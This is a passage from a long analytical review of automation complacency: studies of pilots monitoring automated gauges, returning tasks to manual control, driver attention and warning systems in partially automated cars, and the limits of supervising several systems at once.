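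Surveys can reach working pilots more easily than experiments can. *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* surveyed 273 airline pilots about boredom and their complacency-related mistakes. But pilots can report only the mistakes they noticed, so those who monitor worst may report too few.

Confidence can help people monitor but make it harder for them to manage their workload. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, studied 30 people, most of them student or licensed private pilots. They first watched pairs of lines for half an hour and responded when the lines were slightly taller than usual. Prinzel then divided them into two groups by self-efficacy, their confidence that they could do this task well, although both groups had performed it equally well.

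A week later, participants began two days of gauge, tracking and fuel tasks, with the gauge task automated. Prinzel scored monitoring by averaging the share of faults that people detected and the share of non-faults that they correctly left alone. The confident group scored 0.89 and the less confident group 0.74, which would correspond to detection rates of 78% and 48% if nobody gave false alarms. Only the less confident group did clearly worse when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied.

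When the load was high, participants could also hand the tracking task to the automation. In the less confident group, 87% did so. Nobody in the confident group did, and that group rated the work as more demanding. Prinzel wrote that the less confident people then outperformed the others, but did not give separate detection scores for high load to support this. The variation in the main result also looks too small. The reported statistics imply that detection rates within each group had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which is less than chance alone should produce with so few failures. This makes the size of the effect doubtful, though its direction is plausible.

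### Age and flying experience

In experiments with the task battery, older adults monitored automation about as well as younger ones until the load became very high, when the older adults detected fewer failures. This suggests that age reduces spare capacity more than it changes attitudes to automation. In the targeting experiment, complacency also did not differ significantly between younger and older adults.

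In an experiment that Indramani Singh and colleagues reported in 1998, pilots, whose training includes checking instruments, detected more automation failures on the battery's tasks than non-pilots did. But the pilots too did worse when the automation's reliability was constant. Singh, Singh and colleagues reviewed this work in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (2008) and described the pilots' complacency as similar to that of non-pilots.

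In 2001 Scott Galster and Parasuraman also found complacency in pilots who used a real cockpit display that monitors the engines and alerts the crew to faults, so the effect probably doesn't come only from the battery's unfamiliar gauges. Experience therefore seems to improve performance without removing the loss caused by reliable automation. Metzger and Parasuraman's fully qualified air traffic controllers were also affected.

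### Practice, priorities and exposure to failures

The simplest kind of training is more practice. In an experiment published in 2000, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman compared 30 and 60 minutes of practice in doing all three tasks by hand. The longer practice did not reduce complacency once automation took over the gauges.

The 2009 experiment tested the effect of practice with the automation itself. People detected 49.3% of failures after 30 minutes of practice and 48.6% after 60 minutes. With 60 people in each group and such large individual differences, the experiment could have missed a benefit of about 12 percentage points, but the results show no sign of one. The automation was as reliable in training as in the test. Singh and colleagues suggested that practice with highly reliable automation had taught people to trust it. If so, more of the same practice might make monitoring worse.

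According to Singh and colleagues' 2008 review, giving people feedback that they had succeeded or failed changed how they rated their workload but not how many automation failures they caught.

Variable-priority training more directly targets how people divide their attention. People practise several tasks together while the instructor changes which one matters most, so they learn to shift attention deliberately. Ulla Metzger and colleagues tried this in 2000 and found a trend towards better monitoring, but it was not statistically significant. Priorities clearly can affect monitoring while people are following them, as in Stasch and Mack's experiment with gaze scores, but it is harder to show that practice with changing priorities has a lasting effect.

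Training works best when it exposes people to automation failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended responses, and participants could check its diagnoses against the system's data. The researchers measured complacency by how much of the necessary information participants looked up before accepting the advice, rather than inferring it from mistakes.

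People who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice significantly more than those who had not, but even they did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

In SEEV terms, experiencing a failure raises a person's expectation that looking will reveal something. Failures during ordinary use may not have the same effect, perhaps because people miss them. Failures occurred in every block of the battery experiments, but participants missed many of them, and an unnoticed failure gives a person no reason to look more often. During training, an instructor can make sure that trainees notice a failure.

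The result does not transfer directly to the gauges, because Bahner's participants had to decide whether to check advice in front of them, whereas someone watching for a silent failure has to look without a prompt. Later experience could also undo the training. If automation fails once in several years, an operator will see it work thousands of times after seeing a few failures in the simulator. Repeating the training might slow this, but how often it would need repeating is a separate question.

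### Choosing and preparing operators

A rough calculation shows how much selection might achieve. Suppose that people's true detection rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, similar to the spread in the 2009 experiment, and that a questionnaire really has a correlation of −0.42 with detection. If an employer hires the half of applicants with the lowest complacency scores, their average detection rate will be higher than that of all applicants by about

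0.42 × 0.8 × 30 = 10 points,

where 0.8 is how far the average of the better half of a normal distribution lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. That would be worth having if the correlation were real, but it would raise detection only from 42% to 52% for the most reliable automation in that experiment. The difference between constant and variable reliability in 1993 was 49 points.

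Testing applicants on the task itself should work better than a questionnaire, but the test would have to include monitoring automation. The 2009 experiment admitted only people who had scored at least 60% on the gauges in manual practice, and they still missed half of the automation failures. A test with realistic automation would need many hours to include enough failures to distinguish skill from luck. Selecting for confidence would be risky, since Prinzel's confident participants refused help when they were busiest.

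The evidence is stronger for exposure to failures than for selection, and employers have good reason to include it in training. Neither method is enough to make a single human monitor a dependable safeguard. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, but Bahner's experiment suggests that training can at least reduce insufficient checking. Airlines select and train their pilots carefully, yet the experienced 747 pilots in Sarter's study often missed changes of autopilot mode.

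## Returning automated tasks to manual control

Selection and training try to change the operator, but a designer can also change the task by occasionally returning it to manual control for a few minutes. The operator then performs the task instead of only monitoring it, and ideally monitors better once the automation resumes. This is one form of adaptive task allocation, the practice of moving a task between operator and automation during operation, either on a schedule or in response to measurements.

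Much of the early interest in adaptive allocation came instead from wanting to relieve busy pilots. The US Navy funded a research programme on it because pilots of tactical aircraft could not process all their information in time, and *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from the programme. But automating a task gives the operator an additional monitoring task, as *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) points out. Returning the task to manual control means the operator performs it instead of monitoring it, which temporarily adds work in the hope of a later benefit.

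### Four triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule. For example, after automation has handled the gauges in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for 40 minutes, a message warns the operator of the change and the response keys become active. For the next ten minutes, the operator has to find and correct every gauge fault. After another warning, the automation takes over again. Researchers call this model-based allocation because the schedule is based on a prediction of when people will monitor badly. It needs no sensors, but the task returns at the same time whether or not the operator has been attentive.

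With a critical-event trigger, an outside event starts the cycle of automating a task and returning it to the operator. For example, when several new targets appear on a fighter's radar, the automation takes over the gauges so that the pilot can deal with the targets. The pilot gets the gauges back when the targets have gone. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that such a rule follows the mission closely but may automate a task when the pilot could have coped without help.

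With a performance trigger, the program counts how many automation failures the operator has caught and returns the task to manual control only if that number falls below a criterion. It can't do this until some failures have occurred. If the gauge automation were 99.7% reliable and the battery produced its usual 16 faults every ten minutes, the operator would face one failure about every three and a half hours, and the program would need about 35 hours to record ten.

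Physiological triggers avoid that wait, since the body gives a continuous signal. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared a heart-rate trigger with a performance trigger, while other researchers have used brain waves. One index of engagement is

20 × beta / (alpha + theta),

where the three terms are the shares of electrical power in fast (beta), medium (alpha) and slow (theta) brain waves. Suppose an operator's normal value is 5, from 15% beta and 60% alpha and theta together. If beta falls to 12% and the other two rise to 64%, the index drops to 3.75 and the system hands over a task. When the index climbs back above normal, the automation takes the task again. The method is only as good as the link between the index and the operator's attention.

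### The 1996 experiment

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a temporary return to manual control improves monitoring afterwards. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand over three 30-minute sessions, while the gauge task was automated and the automation sometimes failed. One group did the gauge task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a criterion returned to manual control. The gauge task stayed automated throughout for everyone else.

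All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before.

The researchers had already described an experiment of this design, with 18 non-pilots, in Morrison's 1993 collection. The criterion in the performance-based group was 57%. Detection averaged about 35% in the first four ten-minute blocks and did not differ significantly between the groups. After the manual block, the two adaptive groups averaged about 62%. A second paper in the collection reports 60% in the first automated block after the manual one, compared with roughly 30% for the control group, and a narrowing gap over the remaining blocks. One paper reports nine blocks and the other twelve, so it is unclear whether the researchers followed the gain for 40 minutes or 70.

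A 30-point gap is large, but the groups were small. If each group had six people, and each person faced between two and seven failures per block as in the same researchers' earlier work, the gap in that first block is between 1.8 and 3.4 standard errors. The average over several blocks is stronger evidence, although differences between people make it less precise than one would estimate from the number of failures alone.

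The schedule and the performance criterion produced about the same benefit, but this is weak evidence about which is better because the two groups probably received much the same treatment. Someone who detects 35% of failures, and has faced eight of them, will fall below a criterion of 57% about nine times in ten, so most people in the performance-based group would have got the gauges back anyway. Some better monitors would also have fallen below the criterion by chance, including about one in five of those whose true detection rate is 70%.

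Experienced pilots benefited too. Pilots who returned to manual control of the gauges detected failures as well as those who did not in the first four blocks, and significantly better afterwards. In another experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice, in the fifth and eighth blocks. Their detection improved after the first return, and overall it stayed above its earlier level. The researchers suggested that repeated returns could prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, but two returns within about two hours are limited evidence for that.

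A later attempt did not reproduce the effect. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested 60 people on the original battery and its successor, MATB-II, with old and new kinds of screen. Four groups took manual control of the gauge task halfway through, and a fifth did not. This made no significant difference, although Mustapha Mouloua worked on both this study and the 1996 one. The control group used only the original battery on an old screen, so the cleanest comparison was with the one other group that used the same combination. If each group had 12 people, and their scores varied as much as those in the 2009 reliability study, the experiment would have had little more than an even chance of detecting a benefit of 27 points. The result makes a benefit of that size less likely but doesn't rule it out.

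### Fast switching

People might also perform a task worse after it returns to manual control. In a 1992 short-cycle study, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do the tracking, gauge and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, three groups of six each had a different task automated, while the remaining six people did an unrelated reaction test. Everyone then did all three tasks by hand for another ten minutes. They completed four of these half-hour cycles over two days.

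Having one fewer manual task helped both tracking and gauge monitoring, but the benefit was statistically reliable only early in the experiment. Performance kept improving with practice when all three tasks were manual but did not improve consistently when one was automated, so the gap closed.

The researchers found no drop in performance when the automated task returned to manual control. Scores after the return were on average 3.75% better than before the automation began, but participants were still learning, which could have hidden a small loss. Ten minutes is also far too short to forget how to do a task. The study shows that a return to manual control can be harmless, but it cannot show that a return helps people catch failures, because the automation had only small lapses and never failed outright.

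Switching a task between automated and manual control too often can hurt performance. In an experiment described in Morrison's collection, the tracking task was switched three to ten times in 20 minutes, and people who had more switches did worse on every measure. Performance suffered slightly less when people chose when to switch than when the computer chose. These results were preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have asked for automation more often.

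### Switching by brain signal

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested switching by the engagement index. Students managed fuel by hand and watched automated gauges that failed to correct either 10% or 35% of faults. For half of the students, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control according to their own brain waves. Each of the others got the same sequence of switches as a student in the first group, regardless of their own brain waves. This comparison separates the effect of the switches' timing from the effect of switching at all.

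The timing of the switching made no significant difference to tracking, fuel management, rated workload or the detection of gauge failures. Students with brain-based switching caught 87% of the failures, compared with 77% for the others. Each group had 18 students after exclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +27 percentage points, so brain-based switching could still have a large benefit or do modest harm.

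One result did favour the brain-based system. When the screen went blank and students had to recall readings from the surrounding displays, those with high complacency-potential scores did badly if someone else's brain waves had set their schedule, but about as well as students with low scores if their own had. This was one significant interaction among many tests, so it needs replicating.

Earlier studies found better tracking with brain-based switching, but some of them compared it with a system designed to push engagement to extremes, which would be easy to outperform.

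The NASA experiment did not directly test the 1996 remedy, because the students got tracking back while the gauges they monitored stayed automated. Both groups also switched often between manual and automatic tracking, and automatic tracking lasted only about ten seconds at a time on average. The null result therefore counts more against the value of timing switches by brain waves than against returning a monitored task to manual control for ten minutes.

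In a second experiment, other students could press the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds. They rated their workload higher than students whose tracking switched at the same times without a request (73 versus 61 out of 100), and they managed their fuel less well. Most used the automation only about 7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help had become an extra task. Workload was about 20% lower with brain-based switching than with the space bar, but the two were tested in separate experiments.

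### Why monitoring might improve

The manual block may have renewed people's knowledge of the task. Operators had to respond to every gauge fault during the block, which reminded them what a shifted pointer looks like and rewarded them for checking the gauges. In terms of the SEEV model, they came to expect more from looking at the gauges. If so, the benefit should fade under automation, as it did, because operators again find nothing to do most times they look.

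In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) used a network that learns by strengthening and weakening connections between its units. It reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, the advantage of variable reliability and the recovery after a temporary return to manual control. The decline may occur because, while the automation corrects the gauges, the operator repeatedly sees a shifted pointer and does nothing, and so learns to do nothing. Manual control may then restore monitoring by replacing that habit with a response. But because the model fits results that were already known, it shows only that simple learning could be enough to produce them.

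Lower trust is a less natural explanation. Unlike training that exposes people to the automation's failures, the manual block gives them no new evidence against it, because the automation is off and makes no mistakes. They may still infer from getting the task back that something is wrong with the automation or with their own monitoring. Trust ratings taken before and after the block would help show whether this happens.

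A break in routine could also help by keeping people from settling into a fixed attitude to the automation, as variable reliability does. But an interruption alone is probably not enough, because the control group also had one between sessions and its monitoring stayed poor.

People might simply learn from the manual block that the gauges matter. In the short-cycle study, people asked afterwards about the automation's small lapses reported about 30% of them in the first cycle and nearly 60% in the fourth, apparently because they had learned to expect the question. If asking people about the automation can improve monitoring this much, designers may not need to switch it off.

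An experiment could separate these explanations by having different groups spend ten minutes monitoring the gauges manually, doing another task manually, resting, or answering questions about the gauges. If only manual monitoring of the gauges helped, renewed knowledge would be the best explanation. If the questions worked equally well, they would be the easier remedy.

### The cost of a return

The benefit of automation is lost while the operator performs the task manually. In the group's experiments, people detected about 75% of gauge faults by hand, whereas an 87.5% reliable system handles 87.5% of them even if the operator ignores it. Returning a task to manual control therefore means more missed faults at first, which better detection later has to make up for.

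Let *r* be the automation's reliability, *m* the share of faults that people detect by hand, *d* their usual detection rate for automation failures, and *g* the gain in that rate after a manual block. If the gain lasts for *k* blocks, more faults are handled overall when

*k*(1 − *r*)*g* > *r* + (1 − *r*)*d* − *m*.

The table shows how long a full gain of 30 points would have to last to offset ten minutes of manual control, with *m* at 75% and *d* at 30%. It is illustrative and not taken from any of the studies.

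| Reliability of the automation | Time the gain must last |
|---|---|
| 56.25% | None, because people do better by hand |
| 87.5% | 43 minutes |
| 95% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 13.5 hours |
| 99.7% | 46 hours |

The measured gain was already shrinking during the experiment, so returning a task with highly reliable automation to manual control would probably cause more misses than it prevented. It could still reduce total harm if missing an automation failure does far more harm than missing a fault during the manual block. Designers could also prevent most of the misses during the manual block by letting the automation run in the background and step in when the operator misses something, provided that the operator does not come to rely on this backup too.

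The system may also return a task at a bad moment. An operator's detection rate can fall because they have lost interest in the gauges, which calls for giving them the task, or because their other tasks have become overwhelming, which calls for reducing their work. A trigger based on performance alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it could add work during an emergency. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people within a band of suitable workload, since underload can be as harmful as overload. That requires measuring workload as well as performance.

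Each switch can also cause confusion over whether the operator or the automation is in control. The crew of Flight 401 did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and a system that regularly returns tasks to manual control creates many more such changes. Experimenters at Catholic University warned participants of some switches, which probably made those switches easier to handle than unexpected ones. A warning also competes for attention with whatever else the operator is doing.

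Letting the operator refuse a switch may reduce both problems. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a scheme in which the system normally chooses the level of automation, but the operator can override it when they see a need and have time. The scheme improved performance in simulated control of a robotic arm. In the Navy programme, one group could also veto the return of the gauges. Early results showed no clear advantage over groups without the veto, and no sign that it was harmful.

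Some automated tasks no longer have an operator who can do them well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with its human operator rather than remove them, and that designers still leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who takes over only when something goes wrong gets little practice in normal operation. Regularly returning the task to manual control could maintain the operator's skill if the practice starts early. After years of automation, the first few returns would be risky, and it would be safer to do them in a simulator.

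### Recent work and practical use

Recent work has tended to use triggers to relieve operators. In the 2025 study of US Army aviators by Ranes and colleagues, the system offered automation when performance dropped, which is the opposite of giving a task back. The untested 2026 proposal by Conklin and colleagues for submarine crews is closer to the 1996 idea, because people would regularly review a sample of the AI's cases.

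All the evidence that monitoring improves after a task is returned to manual control comes from laboratory flight tasks, not from equipment in service. In the nearest familiar practice, airline pilots sometimes switch off the autopilot to keep up their hand-flying skills. They usually choose when to do this and do it in good conditions, which reduces the timing problem. Because the practice serves that purpose, it is not evidence that pilots monitor the autopilot more closely afterwards.

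## Drivers of partially automated cars

Partially automated cars control their own speed and steering by combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (fully self-driving). Either system alone is Level 1, and the two together are Level 2.

A Level 2 car leaves the monitoring to the driver, who must still detect objects and events, respond to them, and take over whenever the automation cannot cope (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019, *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*). The car may give no warning before it fails, for example if it does not recognise a stopped vehicle. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver only has to take over when prompted. Level 3 cars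 are designed to let the driver read a message while the car is driving, but a driver who does so in a Level 2 car has stopped monitoring.

Drivers choose what else to do, if anything, and can put a phone down when traffic gets heavier. In laboratory studies, researchers assign the concurrent task, and participants in the battery experiments could not drop the tracking task in the same way. Drivers' freedom to choose may make concurrent tasks less harmful on the road than in the laboratory, but it also makes the effects of those tasks harder to measure, because drivers may pick up a phone mainly where driving is easy, and those who do so often may differ from other drivers in other ways.

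### A failure on a simulated automated highway

In 1999 Dick de Waard and colleagues published an experiment in which 20 people drove on a simulated automated highway, where cars could drive themselves in closely spaced groups. In one drive the automation failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimetres behind the vehicle in front. Half of the drivers did not respond, but with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. De Waard later presented this result in his lecture *Automatisch rijden*.

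The drivers found automated driving less effortful than normal driving, and physiological measurements showed lower activation, so underload may have contributed. Some drivers may have misjudged what was normal, because in some automated drives their car followed the one ahead by only a quarter of a second, about 7 metres at 100 km/h. De Waard's group concluded that drivers who are expected to step in should not have a passive role, and that designers should make failures easy to notice.

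### A month with a partially automated Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on trials in which people borrow a car for a month and are filmed driving it. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of these trials, in which 29 people from the Boston area drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Volvo's software changed twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

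The table shows the share of their time on highways that the drivers spent on visual-manual tasks, which need the eyes and a hand. These include using a phone or the car's screen, eating and grooming. The researchers also counted simply holding a phone.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Using Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
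| Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Using Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first did tasks other than driving less often with Pilot Assist than without it, but did them more often with it in the second fortnight, as one would expect if drivers grow complacent with experience. However, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) overstates this by reporting that all three groups did such tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Weighted by hours over the whole month, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual driving time on them. For group B the figures were 11% and 12%.

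The increases in those two groups are also based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. In group A, visual-manual tasks as a whole did not differ statistically significantly between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight.

Group C provides much more data, and its drivers were busy with other things about a third of the time from the start. They also drove more on highways than the others, and their training had emphasised the benefits of the automation, so the new software is only one possible reason for the difference. Drivers in all groups chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they did so on quiet stretches, where they might have done other things anyway, the comparison with manual driving exaggerates the effect of the automation.

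Phone use did not rise consistently. The share of Pilot Assist time that drivers spent manipulating a phone, for example to type, rose from 1.3% to 6.3% in group A but fell from 0.6% to zero in group B and from 0.8% to 0.4% in group C. Over all its driving, group C held a phone 9% of the time, which a driver can do while watching the road, but manipulated one only 0.5% of the time.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues had already reported on Group A in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). With adaptive cruise control alone, these ten drivers were no more disengaged than in manual driving, perhaps because they still had to steer. The paper's best-known result is the increase in hands-free driving with Pilot Assist. According to the corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were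 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the later analysis of the same group, the odds ratio is 17 compared with manual driving and just under 10 compared with their own first fortnight. Hands-free driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist, which is less than four minutes in the second fortnight.

The three-group study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, was published in a journal in September 2025, but its drivers took part between 2016 and 2019. It is therefore better evidence of how people adapt to automation than of how distracted they are in the newest cars.

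### Where Autopilot drivers look

Drivers' eye movements may change in much less than a fortnight. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* used recordings of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to examine whether drivers disengage because Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, has been on for a long time. Drivers glanced down and at the central dashboard screen more immediately after switching Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. They also looked away from the road more often and for longer with Autopilot.

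A vigilance decrement is a gradual loss of attention, so it cannot explain a change that happens immediately. The owners seem to have decided that they could look away, probably because of what they had learned on earlier drives. That decision resembles the choice to rely on automation.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, the same group (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) studied 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off themselves in non-critical situations. They built a statistical model that simulates how long drivers' glances last around these moments and the order in which drivers look at different places. They argued that the safety effects of inattention will remain unknown until researchers have such a reference for how automation changes visual behaviour.

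Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation switched itself off, drivers looked at the road in shorter glances and often switched between the road and the instrument display. They were probably trying to find out what had happened. An unexpected handover can therefore give drivers another visual task when they most need to watch the road.

### Looking, handling and speaking

Multiple resource theory predicts that talking on the phone interferes less with watching the road than typing a message does. The field trials offer only indirect evidence on this. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined what 14 drivers were doing around the warnings that Autopilot gives to inattentive drivers. Among the warnings with usable video, 46% involved a visual-manual activity and 16% involved a voice-based one, such as talking to a passenger or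 on a hands-free phone.

These figures do not show that visual-manual tasks are three times as distracting, because drivers may do them more often. To compare the tasks, we would need to know how common each is when no warning occurs. The car also detected inattention only through the steering wheel, so it was more likely to react to a driver whose hands were busy than to one absorbed in conversation.

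A driver absorbed in conversation may look at a hazard without recognising it. Voice controls help only if they work without the screen. Mueller and colleagues note that hands-free features can reduce visual-manual activity, depending on how the manufacturer implements them.

### What attention monitors detect

Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers engaged by using monitoring systems that warn them when they seem inattentive. The three common kinds of sensor in these systems measure different behaviour.

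| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Force that turns the wheel slightly | A hand resting still on the wheel, and where the driver is looking |
| Capacitive touch | Contact with the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera | Direction of the head or eyes | Whether the driver takes in what is there |

Cabrall and colleagues surveyed systems on sale in about 2017 and found that most inferred drivers' attention from steering. General Motors was the only maker in their sample to use a camera that watched the driver, and Infiniti's system apparently had no warning for disengaged drivers. *IIHS*, a 2024 article on the trade site Motor1, reported that nearly all of 14 carmakers had received poor IIHS ratings for their driver monitoring. Mueller and colleagues wrote that year that the US traffic safety agency's guidance on such interfaces dated from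 2016, though the agency was collecting data on safeguards in cars on the road.

The cars in the Autopilot study were 2020 Tesla Model 3s. They had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring and relied on steering torque. If the system registered no force on the wheel, it went through up to four stages:

- a grey icon, a text message and a flashing blue light on the central display, with no sound;
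- a red icon, faster flashing and one short tone;
- two short tones;
- a continuous tone, after which the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The silent first stage of the warning could last 15 seconds, during which a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 440 metres. A driver looking at a phone in their lap would probably not notice the warning until the tone sounded. The car had already gone some time without detecting any force when the warning began.

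The 14 drivers had no previous experience of partial automation. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot in a month and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In 52% of the warnings that stayed at the first stage, they already had a hand on the wheel but were apparently not turning it hard enough. The system also accepted other actions as signs of attention. Drivers stopped 126 warnings by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, and 554 by turning a scroll wheel on it.

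The first warning also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When the system did not escalate beyond this warning, drivers spent 77% of their time looking at the road beforehand and 56% during the warning, while time spent looking at the central display rose from 12% to 32%. Afterward, they looked at the road almost as much as before.

A car that uses a camera to detect when drivers look away still needs a rule for how to respond. In a 2014 simulator study that Cabrall and colleagues describe, Natasha Merat's group compared returning control to drivers on a fixed schedule with returning it when they had looked away for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the scheduled returns. The other returns gave control to drivers who had not been watching the road.

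### Learning the warnings

The 14 Autopilot drivers changed their behaviour within weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage warning | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Hand on the wheel when the warning began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

By week 4, drivers triggered more warnings but seldom let them escalate. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in week 1. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel no faster than before, but took it off again about a second sooner once the warning ended. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers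 had learned how long they could do other things before the system became a nuisance.

Escalations may have fallen partly because some drivers learned how hard they had to turn the wheel for the sensor to register it. In the first week, most warnings went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, and eight of the nine lockouts with usable video also began with a hand on the wheel. But escalation was also more likely when drivers spent more time on unrelated activities, so misunderstanding the sensor is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

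Four of the 14 drivers had all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. That driver had fewer as the month went on, which suggests that losing Autopilot was a deterrent, although three of the four tried to switch it back on during the same trip. The sample is too small to show how common such drivers are. The study also covers only the warnings and up to ten seconds before and after each one, and eye data were missing for about a third of the warnings, so it does not show how much drivers looked away over whole trips.

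Whether frequent short lapses are safer than rare long ones depends on their length. Suppose that a hazard appears at a random moment and the driver must see it within *t* seconds. If the driver spends a share *q* of the time looking away, in glances of *g* seconds, and *g* is longer than *t*, the chance of seeing the hazard too late is

*q*(*g* − *t*)/*g*.

In an invented example, a driver with 3 seconds to spare who looks away 15% of the time in 10-second glances would see 10.5% of hazards too late. One who looks away 24% of the time in 4-second glances would see 6% too late, and so would be safer despite looking away more. The formula assumes that drivers understand what is happening as soon as they look back. If they need several seconds to regain a grasp of the traffic, looking up briefly between lapses helps much less. IIHS also described the safety effect of the change in behaviour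 as hard to measure.

### From glances to crashes

None of these trials shows that the extra activity caused more crashes. In manual driving, crash risk is higher when drivers look away from the road for longer, and manipulating a phone also raises it. Mueller and colleagues think the same probably applies to partial automation. But the automation steers and brakes while the driver looks away, so the size of the risk may be quite different. It could be smaller on ordinary roads and larger when the car meets something it cannot handle.

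On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a prototype of a more highly automated vehicle than the Level 2 cars sold to the public, but a paid operator sat at the wheel to step in if it failed. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against complacency. That criticism is fair because Uber had earlier removed the second person from its test cars.

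Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, uses a camera to monitor the driver. In San Antonio in February 2024 and Philadelphia in March 2024, Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, and three people died in total. Camera monitoring evidently does not guarantee that a driver will respond to a stopped car. It is unclear from the collisions alone whether the drivers were busy with something else or were looking ahead without noticing the danger.

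In 2020, Ian Reagan of IIHS said that in every investigation he had seen of a fatal crash with partial automation, investigators had found driver disengagement to be a major factor. This is good evidence that inattention contributes to such crashes, but it can't be used to measure the added risk. Investigators do not examine the many trips on which a driver looked at a phone and nothing happened, and distraction also causes crashes in cars without automation.

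The field trials are far too small to provide the crash rates researchers need to estimate the risk. Suppose that manual drivers crash once every 500,000 miles. At that rate, the Autopilot drivers' 12,161 miles would produce 0.02 crashes on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled crash rate, a study would need about 12 million miles with automation and as many without.

Insurers have data on enough miles, but their claims do not usually record whether the automation was on or what the driver was doing. As of 2020, IIHS reported that field tests had suggested a safety benefit from adaptive cruise control, but neither field tests nor insurance claims showed an additional benefit from lane centring. If people use automation for a fifth of their miles, and it doubles their risk of crashing during those miles, their total crashes rise by at most about 20%. The rise would probably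 be smaller, because people use automation mainly on highways, which have the lowest rates of fatal crashes. For the same reason, automation can look safe in a comparison of crashes per mile with and without it, even if drivers monitor it badly, unless researchers compare the same kinds of road.

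## How many systems one person can supervise

Unlike a driver watching one automated car, an operator with several drones has to leave the others unattended while helping one of them, so attending to each drone is a concurrent task that competes with monitoring the rest. In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted one person to direct several robots or aircraft began calculating how many that person could keep working at once, a number they called fan-out. The calculation suits systems that stop or alert the operator when something goes wrong, but it is much less useful for systems that fail silently.

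### Neglect time and interaction time

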